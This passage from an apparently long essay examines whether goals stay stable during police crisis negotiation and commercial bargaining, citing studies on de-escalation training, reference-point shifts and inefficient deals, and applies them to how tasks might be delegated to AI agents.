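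Hilling backed away to gain time and moved so that the stopped cars would not be in his line of fire. When the man walked towards some drivers, Hilling told the other officers to shoot. The officers, who were standing elsewhere, thought they still had control and held their fire. The man began to stagger, an officer used a Taser, and they arrested him alive. Police in Maryland had wanted him for murder.

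Within a few minutes, Hilling's goal changed from identifying a stranger to defending himself, then to keeping his distance, then to protecting drivers. Each goal followed from the same priorities plus a new fact. Even the disagreement over whether to shoot seems to have been about how much danger the drivers were in, since nobody doubted that their lives mattered. Hilling also refused to adopt the man's goal: "I'm not going to kill you just because that's what you want."

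### The stairway from listening to a change of behaviour

Negotiators usually have more time than Hilling did, and most of their work doesn't involve hostages. In *Effective Police Negotiation*, Grubb (2023) cites a study of Scottish deployments between 2005 and 2008, 59% of which involved a threat of deliberate self-harm. Grubb also cites American figures showing that 90% of critical incidents involved no hostages.

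The best-known method is the Behavioral Change Stairway Model, from the Crisis Negotiation Unit of the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Suppose a man is standing on the wrong side of a bridge railing:

1. **Active listening.** The negotiator asks open questions, repeats the man's points in other words, names the emotion she hears and leaves silences.
2. **Empathy.** She shows that she understands how his life looks to him.
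3. **Rapport.** He begins to trust her.
4. **Influence.** She makes a small request, and a larger one later. Grubb's example is to ask him to keep both hands on the railing while they talk, and afterwards to continue the conversation on the safe side. People who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something bigger.
5. **Behavioural change.** He climbs back over.

Listening comes first because extreme emotion makes it harder to weigh options, and Grubb argues that a negotiator who hasn't calmed someone down is unlikely to persuade them. Simon Wells, an experienced crisis negotiator, adds a correction from later research, which is that the negotiator has to maintain rapport until the end rather than treat it as a completed step.

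The evidence for the stairway is weaker than its popularity suggests. Grubb writes that nobody has yet validated a model of effective negotiation derived from data. Archer objects that British police training uses fixed models that take influence for granted and doesn't explain the theory behind them. Studies of real negotiations have also contradicted some of the usual advice. *Understanding the Communication Dynamics Inherent to Police Hostage and Crisis Negotiation* (Grubb, 2021) describes one in which negotiators made progress by challenging a suicidal person's reasoning, which earlier guidance advised against. It also compares two studies of how closely negotiators and subjects matched each other's language style. One found more matching in successful negotiations, while the other found more in cases that ended in suicide.

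A negotiator using the stairway wants the man on the bridge to live throughout the conversation, and she hopes that what he wants will change.

### Three kinds of goal in one conversation

The father who has barricaded himself in with his children may have several kinds of goals, which the communication scholars Wilson and Putnam call *instrumental*, *relational* and *identity* goals. Instrumental goals are about concrete results, and he may want a lawyer or a promise about prison. Relational goals are about the relationship between two people, and he may want the negotiator to stop giving him orders. Identity goals are about how someone sees himself and wants others to see him, and he may want everyone to know that he is a good father.

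Wilson and Putnam argued that negotiators manage several conflicting goals at once and often reframe them as they go. They complained that most negotiation theorists treated goals as concerned only with the task and fixed before the talks began. Some goals cover the whole negotiation and others a single remark, so the father can switch from demanding a lawyer to defending his honour and back within a minute without changing his mind about how he wants the day to end.

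Their complaint covered bargaining of every kind, where preferences can shift too. The psychologist Paul Taylor used the same three types in a model of crisis talks, the *cylinder model*. In Wells's summary, it describes each stretch of talk in three ways:

- **Orientation:** whether the speaker is avoiding the issue, competing or cooperating.
- **Motivation:** whether the talk is about an instrumental, relational or identity goal.
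- **Intensity:** how strongly the speaker expresses it.

When the father says "I'll send one of them out if you move that van," he is being cooperative and instrumental, but when he says "You people have no idea what I've done for this family," he is being competitive and talking about identity. If the negotiator answers the second remark by offering to move the van, the offer addresses a goal the father isn't pursuing at that moment. Wells writes that communication succeeds when the negotiator's frame matches the subject's, and that someone speaking with great intensity can't change frames until the intensity falls.

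### Reading two attacks after the event

Wells applies the model to two terrorist attacks. On 12 June 2016, Omar Mateen killed many people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, then called 911 and declared his allegiance to the leader of Islamic State. The dispatcher asked for his name twice, then asked where he was. Mateen named the city, and the call ended.

In Wells's reading, Mateen began cooperatively, offering information and seeking recognition as a soldier. The dispatcher replied with instrumental questions, which Wells classes as competitive, and Mateen turned avoidant. He said little to the negotiators afterwards and died in a gunfight with police. Wells thinks exploring how Mateen saw himself could have been useful.

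The other attack was on the Hypercacher kosher supermarket in Paris, on 9 January 2015. Amedy Coulibaly had killed several people and taken hostages. As police tried to get in through the rear door, he threatened to kill everyone. The negotiator told Coulibaly that he had wanted to die like a soldier and should come out. Coulibaly raised the front shutters and ran at the police, who shot him dead. He had not killed any more hostages. Wells sees this as a successful match between two identity frames, but one to use only with extreme caution and as a last resort.

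These interpretations come from someone who already knew how both attacks ended, so the two cases make the model easier to understand but can't test it. In Orlando, the dispatcher needed an address to send help to, so the questions had a purpose that the model leaves out. In Paris, police were forcing the rear door at the same moment, and Coulibaly might have run out whatever the negotiator said. Wells concedes that a different answer to Mateen's call might have changed nothing.

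### What nine negotiations can show

*A Partial Order Scalogram Analysis of Communication Behavior in Crisis Negotiation* (Taylor, 2002) split transcripts of nine negotiations into 189 episodes and arranged them on a scale of competitiveness. Behaviour alternated between periods of growing cooperation and growing competition. The more competitive a negotiation became, the less likely it was to succeed, and once an episode passed a threshold of extreme competition, the negotiation always failed. Unsuccessful negotiations ended with competition rising.

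Whether hostage takers become more or less cooperative may depend on why they took hostages. Donohue, Ramesh and Borchgrevink (1991), in *Crisis Bargaining*, studied nine negotiations. Mentally ill hostage takers became cooperative early and more competitive later. Criminals whom police had interrupted did the opposite, and hostage takers in domestic disputes stayed competitive throughout.

Taylor and Donald (2003), in *Foundations and Evidence for an Interaction-based Approach to Conflict Negotiation*, studied nine hostage negotiations and 20 divorce mediations to find what best predicts the next move. A chain of cue, response, cue and response reduced uncertainty about behaviour by over 70%, compared with about 10% for knowing about differences between individuals and less than 1% for knowing the context of the negotiation.

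To illustrate these percentages, suppose a speaker can make 16 kinds of move, all equally likely. The uncertainty is 4 bits, because four yes-or-no questions would identify the move. Cutting it by 70% leaves 1.2 bits, which is like guessing between two or three moves. A 10% cut leaves about 12 moves, and a 1% cut leaves nearly all 16.

So what people do in a siege seems to depend far more on what the two sides have just said than on what kind of siege it is. That would be bad news for any plan written out in full before the first call. But the evidence comes from small samples that are now more than 20 years old, and several things could make it look stronger than it is:

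- **The 189 episodes are not 189 independent cases.** They come from nine conversations. If four of the nine passed Taylor's threshold, all four could fail by chance about one time in 16, even if half of such negotiations succeed in general.
- **Long chains can look predictive when data are scarce.** With 16 kinds of move there are 4,096 possible sequences of three. Many of those that occur in a small sample will occur only once, and a sequence that occurs once appears to predict whatever followed it perfectly. Researchers can correct for this, or better, test the predictions on new negotiations.
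- **Context had less room to help.** A variable that only sorts negotiations into a few types can't remove as much uncertainty as one with thousands of possible values.

The broad finding that behaviour swings during a siege is fairly reliable, since a few recordings would be enough to show it. Confirming the threshold and the exact percentages would require new data.

Predicting behaviour is also different from measuring goals. Two men may both shout that they will shoot, one because he wants to and the other because he is terrified that police are about to come in. A coder will give both threats the same code because the words are the same, and a good statistical model might correctly predict that both men will shout again. Neither the code nor the prediction would show which of them wants to surrender. Taylor's data therefore show that conversations change direction, but not how often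 the people in them changed their minds.

### Whose goal changes

In a police encounter, the objective belongs to the police and the public they act for. The subject's goals are facts that the delegate has to discover and respond to. Many accounts of changing goals in crisis negotiation describe changes in the subject's goals, which readers can easily mistake for changes in the objective.

| Kind of change | Example | Whose goal | Does the police objective change? |
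|---|---|---|---|
| Change of means | Hilling backs away instead of firing again | The officer's immediate aim | No |
| Disclosed goal | A cornered robber explains that he is afraid the arresting officers will assault him | The robber's | No |
| Revised goal | The man on the bridge decides that he wants to live | The man's | No, the negotiator has achieved it |
| Disputed goal | A court accepts a shooting that police leaders think officers should have avoided | The public's | Nobody settled it beforehand |

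The robber's fear is one of Wells's examples. He describes asking a suspect what is keeping him from coming out. The answer is usually a condition, such as reassurance about the arrest. The suspect may have had that condition from the beginning, so a negotiator who asks early can save hours.

When the cancer patient came to prefer time at home to a longer life, the objective of her treatment changed, because the treatment exists to serve her. The police never accepted the wish to die of the man on the bridge as their objective, so their objective stays the same when he gives it up, and they have succeeded by their original criterion.

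The remark to Coulibaly probably did not reflect a change in what the police wanted, though it looks more like one because it meant giving up on everyone coming out alive. The French police would very probably have said beforehand that the hostages' lives came before that of a man about to shoot them. If so, they had that priority from the start and did not need to state it until he made the threat.

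Cases where the police truly revise their goal are harder to find. Suppose officers come to arrest a man for a minor theft, and he locks himself in with a knife and says he will kill himself. After three hours the commander sends everyone home. If she would have agreed at the outset that a theft isn't worth a death, she has only changed the means. But if she arrived convinced that police must never back down, and gave up that view while listening to him, she has revised the goal. There could also be a dispute, if the negotiator wants another three hours and the commander doesn't.

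Nobody has counted how often each kind of change occurs, but in the cases here, police nearly always change the means rather than the goal. The aim of preserving life stays the same throughout, so these tasks are more stable than they first appear. Their goals are still unclear, because "preserve life" doesn't specify how much risk an officer should accept for the sake of a man with a knife. Nobody has defined that trade-off as precisely as the designers of ACAS X defined the penalty for a needless climb. An AI system might fail at this work because it lacks those weights or because it misreads people. Either would be a reason not to delegate the work to it, but both are different problems from a goal that changes partway through.

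### A legal standard that courts apply afterwards

American law's definition of acceptable force shows that a criterion can stay the same for decades without specifying what to do next.

In 1984 Dethorne Graham, who had diabetes, felt his blood sugar dropping. He went into a shop for orange juice, saw the queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was travelling in. Other officers handcuffed him, ignored a friend's explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car. Graham had done nothing wrong, but he came away with a broken foot and an injured shoulder.

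The Supreme Court's ruling in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) still governs cases about excessive force by police. Force is lawful if it is "objectively reasonable" from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, whatever the officer's motives. Judges assess this afterwards but may not use hindsight, so a fact the officer couldn't have known doesn't count against him.

The Court said that the test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application" (quoted in Constitutional Law Reporter, 2020). *Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?* (Chang, 2022) notes that critics find the test vague, hard for courts to apply and too deferential to the police.

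For years, courts disagreed about how much of an encounter to consider. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Barnes v. Felix* (2025) concerned a traffic stop near Houston, where Roberto Felix had pulled over Ashtian Barnes for unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots into the car, killing Barnes. He fired the first shot two seconds after the jump.

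The lower courts considered only those two seconds, under a rule that confined them to the moment of threat. They ruled for Felix because an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, added a separate opinion saying he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider the whole encounter.

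The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two-second view in May 2025. It held that the inquiry "has no time limit" and that judges may not wear "chronological blinders". Earlier events can help either side, because they can make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether the shooting was lawful. It also left open whether creating the danger, for example by jumping onto a car, counts against an officer.

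The standard's wording is therefore stable, but a court can apply it only after the encounter. Telling a delegate to act reasonably gives it a criterion that someone will use to judge it later. PERF recommends its five steps partly because they help officers explain their decisions in court. However, an explanation that follows the steps neatly could describe how the officer decided, or the officer could have tidied it up afterwards. Anyone reviewing an AI system's account of its own decisions would have the same difficulty telling which had happened.

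The law is also only one of the limits on police work. The Police Executive Research Forum (2024) discusses cases called "lawful but awful". It has seen videos in which officers put themselves in positions that left them no choice but to use deadly force, and it designed ICAT to prevent this. In such a case, a court looking for a violation and a police chief looking for an avoidable death can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the officer did well.

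### Fewer injuries across thousands of encounters

Researchers have tested ICAT by counting how often officers used force and how many people got hurt. The first randomised trial took place in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2019, and a second followed in Indianapolis in 2022 and 2023.

Robin Engel, who led both, explained the design to the Police Executive Research Forum. A police department expects all its officers to get the training, and untrained officers working with trained ones would make the comparison less clear. So the researchers randomised the order in which whole divisions took the course, and compared trained divisions with those still waiting. Statisticians call this a *stepped-wedge* trial.

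*Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2020) reports the Louisville results, and ABC7 Chicago's *I-Team gets inside look at how local police officers learn to defuse* gives the first two to one decimal place. *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training* (Engel, Corsaro and colleagues, 2025) reports the Indianapolis results.

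| | Louisville | Indianapolis |
|---|---|---|
| Officers trained | 1,049 | 1,563 |
| Length of course | Two eight-hour days | Eight hours, without practice scenarios |
| Groups trained in random order | Three, from nine divisions | Three, from six districts |
| People subjected to force | Down 28.1% | Down 19.6% |
| Members of the public injured | Down 26.3% | Down 25.2% |
| Officers injured | Down 36.0% | No significant change |

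The reductions in Indianapolis lasted. Over 18 months, 18.3% fewer people had force used against them and 21.8% fewer suffered injuries.

Part of the fall in force may be due to a 15.3% decline in arrests in Indianapolis after the training, since fewer arrests mean fewer occasions for force. Force fell by 19.6%, but force per arrest fell by only about 5%. Engel and colleagues therefore estimate that the training reduced force by 5.0% to 19.6% and injuries to the public by 11.5% to 25.2%. The lower figures may understate the effect, because officers who have learned to calm people down may have less need to arrest them.

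Other trials have had mixed results. A redesigned safety course in an English police force also reduced the use of force, according to Tactical Science's *Training Changed. Force Dropped. No Added Risk to Officers*. In *Does De-Escalation Training Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?*, Nix notes that some earlier studies found no effect and that hardly any checked whether officers used the skills they had learned. His team watched hundreds of hours of body-camera video to check this.

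In both Louisville and Indianapolis, officers considered the five-step model less useful a few months after the course than at the end of it. In Indianapolis, fewer than half said the training had taught them anything new. The trials are good evidence that the course as a whole reduced harm, at least in these two departments, but they don't show that going back through the model's steps was the reason.

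A count of this kind also cannot guide an officer through a single encounter. In 2018, the year before the training, Louisville officers used force against 458 people, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates such programmes. A 28.1% reduction from that level would mean officers used force against about 129 fewer people a year. Nobody could identify those 129 people, because the estimate comes from comparing groups of encounters, some of which would have ended without force anyway.

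Force is also the right choice in some encounters. On the highway, Hilling shot a man who was attacking him with a knife, then helped to take him alive. Graham was looking for orange juice when police used force on him. Louisville's method of counting would record both encounters as one person subjected to force and one person injured. Such differences roughly cancel out over a year, as long as trained and untrained divisions deal with a similar mix of people, but they still matter to an officer deciding whether to fire.

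The count would also be a dangerous objective for whoever answers the call, even if it is a good way to evaluate a training course. A delegate told to minimise it could use more control holds, which Louisville did not count when they caused no injury, or avoid violent calls altogether.

A police department could use the same kind of trial to test whether giving an AI system part of the work makes encounters safer. The smaller the effect, the longer the trial would take. In a simple comparison of two equally large groups of encounters, a 28% difference would be distinguishable from chance after about 85 uses of force in the untreated group. Detecting a 5% difference would require about 3,000 in that group alone, which is more than the whole city of Louisville would record in six years at its 2018 rate.

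## How what negotiators want changes while they bargain

The police's objective stayed the same when the man on the bridge changed his mind, because they weren't working for him. A bargaining agent, however, works for one of the people whose preferences may change. Someone who asks an agent to negotiate a lease or a salary usually first tells it what matters most to her and how much of one thing she would give up for another. If the bargaining changes these preferences, the agent can follow her original instructions exactly and still bring back a deal she no longer wants.

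Standard economic models of bargaining assume that each side arrives with a fixed ranking of the possible deals, and that no offer it receives can change that ranking. Several experiments have tested this assumption.

### Coming to like an offer by making it

Neale, Ross and Curhan (2002), in *Dynamic Valuation*, had pairs of people negotiate the terms of a student loan face to face, one as the student and the other as a financial aid officer. According to Gimpel (2007), in *Preferences in Negotiations*, each person began a round by writing down an offer covering three issues and rating how desirable they found each possible agreement. The pair then had two and a half minutes to argue. They had a deal as soon as both wrote down the same offer.

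People rated the agreements in every round, so the researchers could track how the ratings changed. People came to like a proposal more after they had offered it, and the effect was stronger if the proposal became the final agreement. Psychologists explain this by *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own opinion. Someone who has just proposed a loan can reduce that discomfort by coming to like the loan more.

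Another theory, *reactance*, predicts that people will value an option less once the other side proposes it. The loan officers did this, but the students did not. The journal version, *Dynamic Valuation* (Curhan, Neale and Ross, 2004), presents evidence for reactance that Gimpel considers inconclusive.

Some participants also rated the proposals before exchanging offers, and some had a short discussion first. Both steps altered the effects. Asking people for their preferences may therefore influence those preferences, which could make it harder to fix an objective by writing it down early.

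### A lift in every offer

In *Endogenous Preferences in Multi-Issue Bargaining*, Gimpel tested whether the other side's offers can also change what someone wants. In April 2005, 47 business students at the University of Karlsruhe logged in from home to negotiate a tenancy with a program that played the landlord. They could bargain over the monthly rent, a lift and a balcony.

The experiment assigned each student at random to one of four scripts. In the first, every offer from the landlord included a lift, and in the second none did. The third and fourth did the same with the balcony. The rest of each offer varied at random, with a slight tendency towards concessions.

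Afterwards a second landlord offered everyone the same contract. The students then stated what rent would make up for losing the lift, and what rent would make up for losing the balcony. Because the scripts were assigned at random, the groups should have demanded about the same compensation unless the earlier offers had influenced them. The table shows the average rent reduction they asked for, presumably in euros a month, across the 42 valid observations.

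| The landlord's offers | Students | To give up the lift | To give up the balcony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always included a lift | 13 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Never included a lift | 14 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Always included a balcony | 7 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Never included a balcony | 8 | 15.2 | 3.9 |

Students who had seen a lift in every offer wanted 12.9 to give it up, compared with 4.9 for students who had never seen one. For the balcony, the figures were 31.3 and 3.9. Both differences were statistically significant, but the differences for the feature that the script left to chance were not.

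The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. In the two balcony groups, the average demands for the *lift* differ by 13.3, which is more than the 8.0 in the groups where Gimpel manipulated the lift. One or two extreme answers could explain this and would have had little effect on Gimpel's test, which compared ranks, but averages of seven or eight people can clearly be far off. The only reward was a lottery for 50 euros in which every participant had the same chance, so a careless answer didn't reduce anyone's chance of winning. Each student stated these prices only once, so the experiment compared different people and never observed one person's preference changing.

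### Why someone turns down an offer worth more

Gimpel's explanation starts from the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it. During a negotiation, a student who keeps receiving offers with a lift may start to treat the lift as hers, even though she doesn't own it. The offer becomes her *reference point*, the level from which she counts gains and losses. Most people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size.

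Suppose a woman is negotiating a job offer. Before the talks, she decides that each €1,000 of salary above €40,000 is worth one point to her, and that each day of holiday above 20 is also worth one point.

1. The employer offers €44,000 and 22 days, worth 6 points. She starts to think of this as the least she will get on either issue.
2. She asks for €46,000 and 24 days, worth 10 points.
3. The employer replies with €42,000 and 29 days, worth 11 points.

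On her own scale, the reply is better than what she has just asked for, so she should take it. But she now measures both packages from the employer's first offer and counts losses double. Her request would gain her 2 on salary and 2 on holiday, a total of 4. The reply would gain her 7 on holiday and lose her 2 on salary. The loss counts as 4, so the total is 3. She turns the reply down and holds out for her request.

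Now suppose the employer had opened with €42,000 and 24 days, which is also worth 6 points. Compared with that offer, her request would gain her 4 points, all on salary. The employer's same reply would gain her 5 points on holiday and lose her nothing, so this time she accepts it.

| | Original scale | After opening offer of €44,000 and 22 days | After opening offer of €42,000 and 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
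| **Her request** (€46,000, 24 days) | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| **Employer's reply** (€42,000, 29 days) | 11 | 3 | 5 |

The two opening offers had the same value to her and she refused both, but which one she received determined whether she took the job. An agent working from her original scale would have accepted the reply in either case, and in the first case she would have been annoyed with the agent.

Real reference points probably move more gradually than this, and a skilled opponent can try to move them. Gimpel suggests that software that helps people negotiate could recommend offers that keep the other side from getting attached to anything. Diplomats know the danger too. On the eleventh day of the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel, Egyptian president Anwar Sadat announced that he was leaving. According to Jimmy Carter, who mediated, Sadat's advisers had warned him that if he signed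 an agreement with the United States alone, Israel could treat every point in it as the starting point for later negotiations. Sadat recognized this risk in advance, but the students in Karlsruhe probably didn't notice that the offers were affecting them.

### Deals that people declined to improve

Much more evidence comes from Inspire, a website on which pairs of strangers have practised negotiating since 1996. In the usual exercise, a maker of bicycle parts and a bicycle manufacturer have to agree on price, delivery time, payment time and the return of defective parts. There are 180 possible contracts. Before the talks, each person rates the issues and options, and Inspire turns the ratings into a score for every contract.

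An agreement is *inefficient* if another contract would give one person a higher score without lowering the other's. When a pair reaches an inefficient agreement, Inspire shows them up to five efficient contracts and invites them to continue. They keep the deal they have unless both agree to a new one, so neither has to accept a lower score.

Cray and Kersten (1999), in *Negotiating Inefficient Compromises*, analysed 528 people who had reached a deal. The deal was inefficient for 318 of them (60.2%), and only 66 of those 318 (20.8%) accepted an invitation to bargain further. Gimpel describes the 20.8% as the share willing to accept the proposed improvements, but Cray and Kersten counted everyone who entered further bargaining. About 40 of the 66 then chose an efficient contract (39.4% did not), which is one in eight of those with something to gain. Gimpel's later book cites a larger set of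 Inspire data, with similar figures of 58% in place of 60.2% and 23% in place of 20.8%.

Gimpel also cites an analysis in which Rudolf Vetschera, who studies negotiation at the University of Vienna, found that people's behaviour contradicted their stated preferences in about 25% of cases. Both results make sense if what people want shifts during the talks, because Inspire would then have been offering them improvements based on preferences they no longer held.

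There are less interesting explanations, and the Inspire data can test some of them.

The scores could have been wrong from the start, because turning a few ratings into scores for 180 contracts leaves plenty of room for error. A contract that scores three points higher on a faulty scale may be no better. Vetschera (2006), in *Preference Structures of Negotiators and Negotiation Outcomes*, found many scores that looked like mistakes. The exercise tells sellers to seek a high price and a long delivery time, but 24% of sellers entered preferences about price that didn't fit this, and 34% did so for delivery. These sellers then bargained for what they had entered, and got worse terms by the standard of their instructions. They had apparently misread their role, and Inspire had recorded what they actually wanted.

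People who gave an issue more weight got better terms on it. The stated preferences of the two sides explained between 24% and 32% of the variation in the terms they agreed. That is good evidence that stated preferences mean something and that not everyone abandoned theirs as soon as the talks began. It doesn't show that people's first stated preferences last, because about 23% of users stated theirs more than once and Vetschera used only the last version. A third of the restatements came within ten minutes of the previous one and were probably corrections. But 42% came a week or more later, in negotiations that could last three weeks at most, and some of those people may have changed their minds.

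Cray and Kersten's data count against the idea that people stopped because they were tired of negotiating. Those who carried on had sent *more* offers than those who stopped, and the time left before the deadline made no difference. The higher number of offers is also a problem for Gimpel's theory, because a longer exchange should have moved people's reference points further and made the proposed contracts less attractive. But persistent people may both send more offers and accept more invitations, so this result doesn't rule out either explanation.

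People may also have wanted to justify agreeing to the first contract, since accepting a better one means admitting that the first was poor. This is hard to separate from a real change in preferences, because the loan experiment suggests that people sincerely come to like what they have agreed to. A buyer's preferences about the contract have changed if she has talked herself into liking her deal, but not if she privately knows the other contract is better and refuses it out of pride.

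Finally, the scores left out some of what negotiators care about. In *What do people value when they negotiate?*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, what had mattered to them in past negotiations. The answers fell into 20 categories, which experts sorted into four groups: the terms, how people felt about themselves, whether the process was fair, and their relationship with the other person. Inspire scored only the terms, although its instructions said that the contract might begin a long relationship between the two firms. A seller who thinks that reopening a settled deal would make her look greedy has a good reason to refuse. Avoiding that impression may have been her goal from the beginning, whether or not she disclosed it.

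We therefore can't assume that all of the 79% who declined had changed their preferences. But their refusals show that an agent that reopened every deal to gain a few more points would often do something its user didn't want.

### When the subject of the talks changes

The experiments so far kept the list of issues fixed. Real negotiators can change the list, and a score that covers only 180 possible contracts can't be used to rate a new contract outside that set.

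Suppose the parts maker can't sell below $4.10 and the bicycle manufacturer can't pay more than $3.90, so no price works. Then the buyer mentions that his workers throw away the retail packaging, which costs the seller 40 cents per part. Without it the seller can go down to $3.70, and any price between $3.70 and $3.90 works for both. The two sides have split one issue, the price of a packaged part, into two: the price of the part and whether to package it. They could also have added an issue, such as a promise to order again next year.

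The talks between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied in 1967, depended on a change of this kind. Egypt wanted all of the peninsula back, and Israel wanted to keep Egyptian tanks away from its border. As long as they argued about where to draw a line across the desert, each kilometre one side gained was lost to the other. The treaty of 1979 gave Egypt the whole peninsula and limited the forces it could keep there. A delegate told to get as many kilometres as possible would have had no way to value that offer.

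In both cases only the means changed, since the manufacturer still wanted affordable parts and Israel still wanted security. The specification failed because it listed one way of achieving the aim as the aim itself. An agent that knows only the scores has to refuse a proposal that nobody foresaw or ask its user about it. It could assess the proposal itself if it knew why the user wanted a low price or a certain border.

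Researchers call the moments when a negotiation changes direction *turning points*. *Take the Right Turn* (Griessmair and Gettinger, 2020) uses a three-stage model by the negotiation researcher Daniel Druckman. First, something triggers the change, such as a new idea, a decision to put the hardest issue aside, or an event outside the room. Second, the negotiation clearly departs from its earlier pattern. The third stage is the consequence, which is the direction the talks take afterwards. It depends on both sides, because one negotiator can ignore a new approach the other proposes.

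Griessmair and Gettinger add shifts in emotion to the list of triggers. They describe a sequence in which one negotiator's tone changes, the other responds with a more generous offer, and the first then confirms the new direction or doesn't, both in tone and in the next offer. They found that emotional signals preceded changes in the offers, and that pairs who reached a deal handled this sequence differently from pairs who failed. An AI agent that tracks only the numbers in the offers would miss the change in tone that starts the sequence.

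A turning point is a sensible time for an agent to check with the person it represents, even though that person's goal may not have changed. The old instructions are most likely to have gaps when the talks take an unexpected direction.

### One price and a fixed limit

Some bargaining does have a stable objective. In *The Dynamic Interplay of Interaction Goals, Emotion, and Conflict Styles*, Zhang, Andreychik and colleagues (2014) asked people to imagine buying a used car. The seller wanted $5,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $4,500. The researchers measured the buyers' goals before and after the buyers learned of the seller's response, which was either angry or compassionate and showed more or less willingness to give way.

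Even here, the importance people attached to the price, the relationship and their own image shifted with John's behaviour. But someone who sends an agent to buy the car can set an objective that doesn't depend on how John behaves. The objective is to get this car as cheaply as possible and never to pay more than $4,500, and anyone can check the result against the receipt.

The car buyer's objective is more stable than the job applicant's because price is the only issue. The applicant's moving reference point made a thousand euros of salary count for more against a day of holiday, which changed how she ranked two packages. The buyer has nothing to trade against price, so paying $4,200 for the car is better than paying $4,300 for it, whatever the seller said first. The offers can affect only the most the buyer is willing to pay, and that limit is already fixed.

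But the limit has to come from outside the bargaining, such as from her bank balance or the price of an equally good car elsewhere. If she just picked a figure that felt reasonable, the talks can shift it. Gimpel describes *auction fever*, in which bidders exceed the maximum they had set themselves. One explanation is that bidders who have held the highest bid for a while begin to feel that the item is theirs, and bid again to avoid losing it. An agent that stops at the original figure protects her from this. Stopping there requires no judgment, and the agent would do the job worse if it kept asking whether she wanted to go a little higher.

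The car on offer and what the buyer knows about it also have to stay the same. If John offers to include winter tyres, or the test drive reveals a noise in the gearbox, there are two issues to negotiate again.

### Which version of a preference to serve

Suppose a woman asks an AI agent to find her a flat and tells it that low rent matters far more than a lift. Three weeks and a dozen offers later, she says she won't live anywhere without one. The agent has found a cheap fourth-floor flat with no lift, which fits what she first asked for. Should it take the flat?

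There is a good case for following her earlier preference. She formed it before anyone had an interest in changing it, while the later one may exist only because the landlord put a lift in every offer, and it may wear off. Gimpel points out that if people return to their original preferences after a negotiation, it would be better to wait a while before suggesting improvements to the deal. An agent that follows every change of mind is also easy to exploit, because an opponent who can't persuade the agent can try to change what the person it represents wants.

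The case for following her later preference is that she will be the one climbing the stairs. Her first list may have been a guess, made before she had looked at any flats, and the bargaining may have taught her what she cares about. If the agent signs the lease anyway, it overrules her in favour of a preference she no longer holds. The objective is hers, and she never agreed to be bound by the first list.

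The reason for the change matters more than its date. If she has learned that she needs a knee operation, the earlier list was based on a mistake about her circumstances, and no one would defend keeping to it. If she wants a lift only because she kept seeing one, she might drop the demand once told this, or say that she has got used to the idea and still wants it. The agent can't tell which reason applies from her words alone, but it can show her both lists, tell her how much rent the lift would add, and ask.

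After that, the agent should normally follow her later answer, because she has chosen it knowingly. The exception is a limit she set to resist her own later wishes, such as a bidder's maximum. The part of the specification that covers who may change it should then identify the limit as one of this kind, and perhaps require a night's sleep before any increase. Without such an instruction, an agent that ignores her latest answer is guessing that she would approve later.

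Delegation might also prevent some of the change. If preferences shift because people make and see offers, someone who leaves the bargaining to an agent and sees only the final contract should be less affected, though none of these experiments tested this. The drawback is that they would also learn nothing from the offers. The woman looking for a flat, for example, might not realize how much she minds the stairs until she moves in.

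## Testing in advance whether an objective will hold

The woman looking for a cheap flat didn't decide she needed a lift until after three weeks of offers. Anyone building an AI agent for tenants would want to know beforehand how many tenants change their minds like that. Researchers have published several schemes for deciding which tasks to give to AI, but none includes that number.

### What the published schemes rate

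One approach is to ask people what they would like AI to do. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, listed 100 tasks, from reading a bedtime story to planning cancer treatment, and had about ten Americans rate each one online. Half imagined doing the task themselves and half imagined asking someone else to do it. Both groups rated the task's difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI, and the first group also rated their motivation. They then chose a degree of delegation from 1 (no AI) to 4 (AI alone). No task averaged 3.5 or more, so people generally did not want to hand any of them over completely. Among those who imagined asking someone else, planning treatment averaged 2.4 for flu and 1.6 for cancer.

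Trust in the machine's ability predicted these choices best, with a correlation of 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. But people hardly agreed about the same task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no more agreement than chance, was 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else and 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves. An average of five such answers is therefore weak evidence about any single task. The survey also records preferences from 2019, when AI could do much less. Its closest question to stability was whether an unpredictable situation was likely to make the task fail, which concerns the surroundings rather than the criterion for success.

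The eleven task characteristics from Tomašev and colleagues are a proposal for describing tasks, not a tested scoring system. In their framework, if the person delegating changes the objective while the task is running, the system reconsiders the plan and may give the work to a different agent. That helps only if she knows that her goal has changed and tells the system. They also recommend handing over a piece of work only when someone can verify the result precisely, and splitting it further when nobody can. But precise verification doesn't show that the objective will hold, since a tenant can confirm that a flat's rent is below her limit and still regret choosing it because of the stairs.

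*HAIF* (Human–AI Integration Framework; Bara, 2026) gives project teams a table for choosing an AI system's autonomy tier. The tier depends on how well defined the task is, how easily someone can check the output, how bad an error would be, and how well the AI has done this type of task before. An AI system with a mature record on a well-defined, easily checked task may work on its own within set limits if errors are minor. If errors could be severe, a person must review everything it produces. Poorly defined work with severe consequences may not be delegated to AI. Moving up a tier takes three to eight rounds of good results, while one critical error moves the system down immediately.

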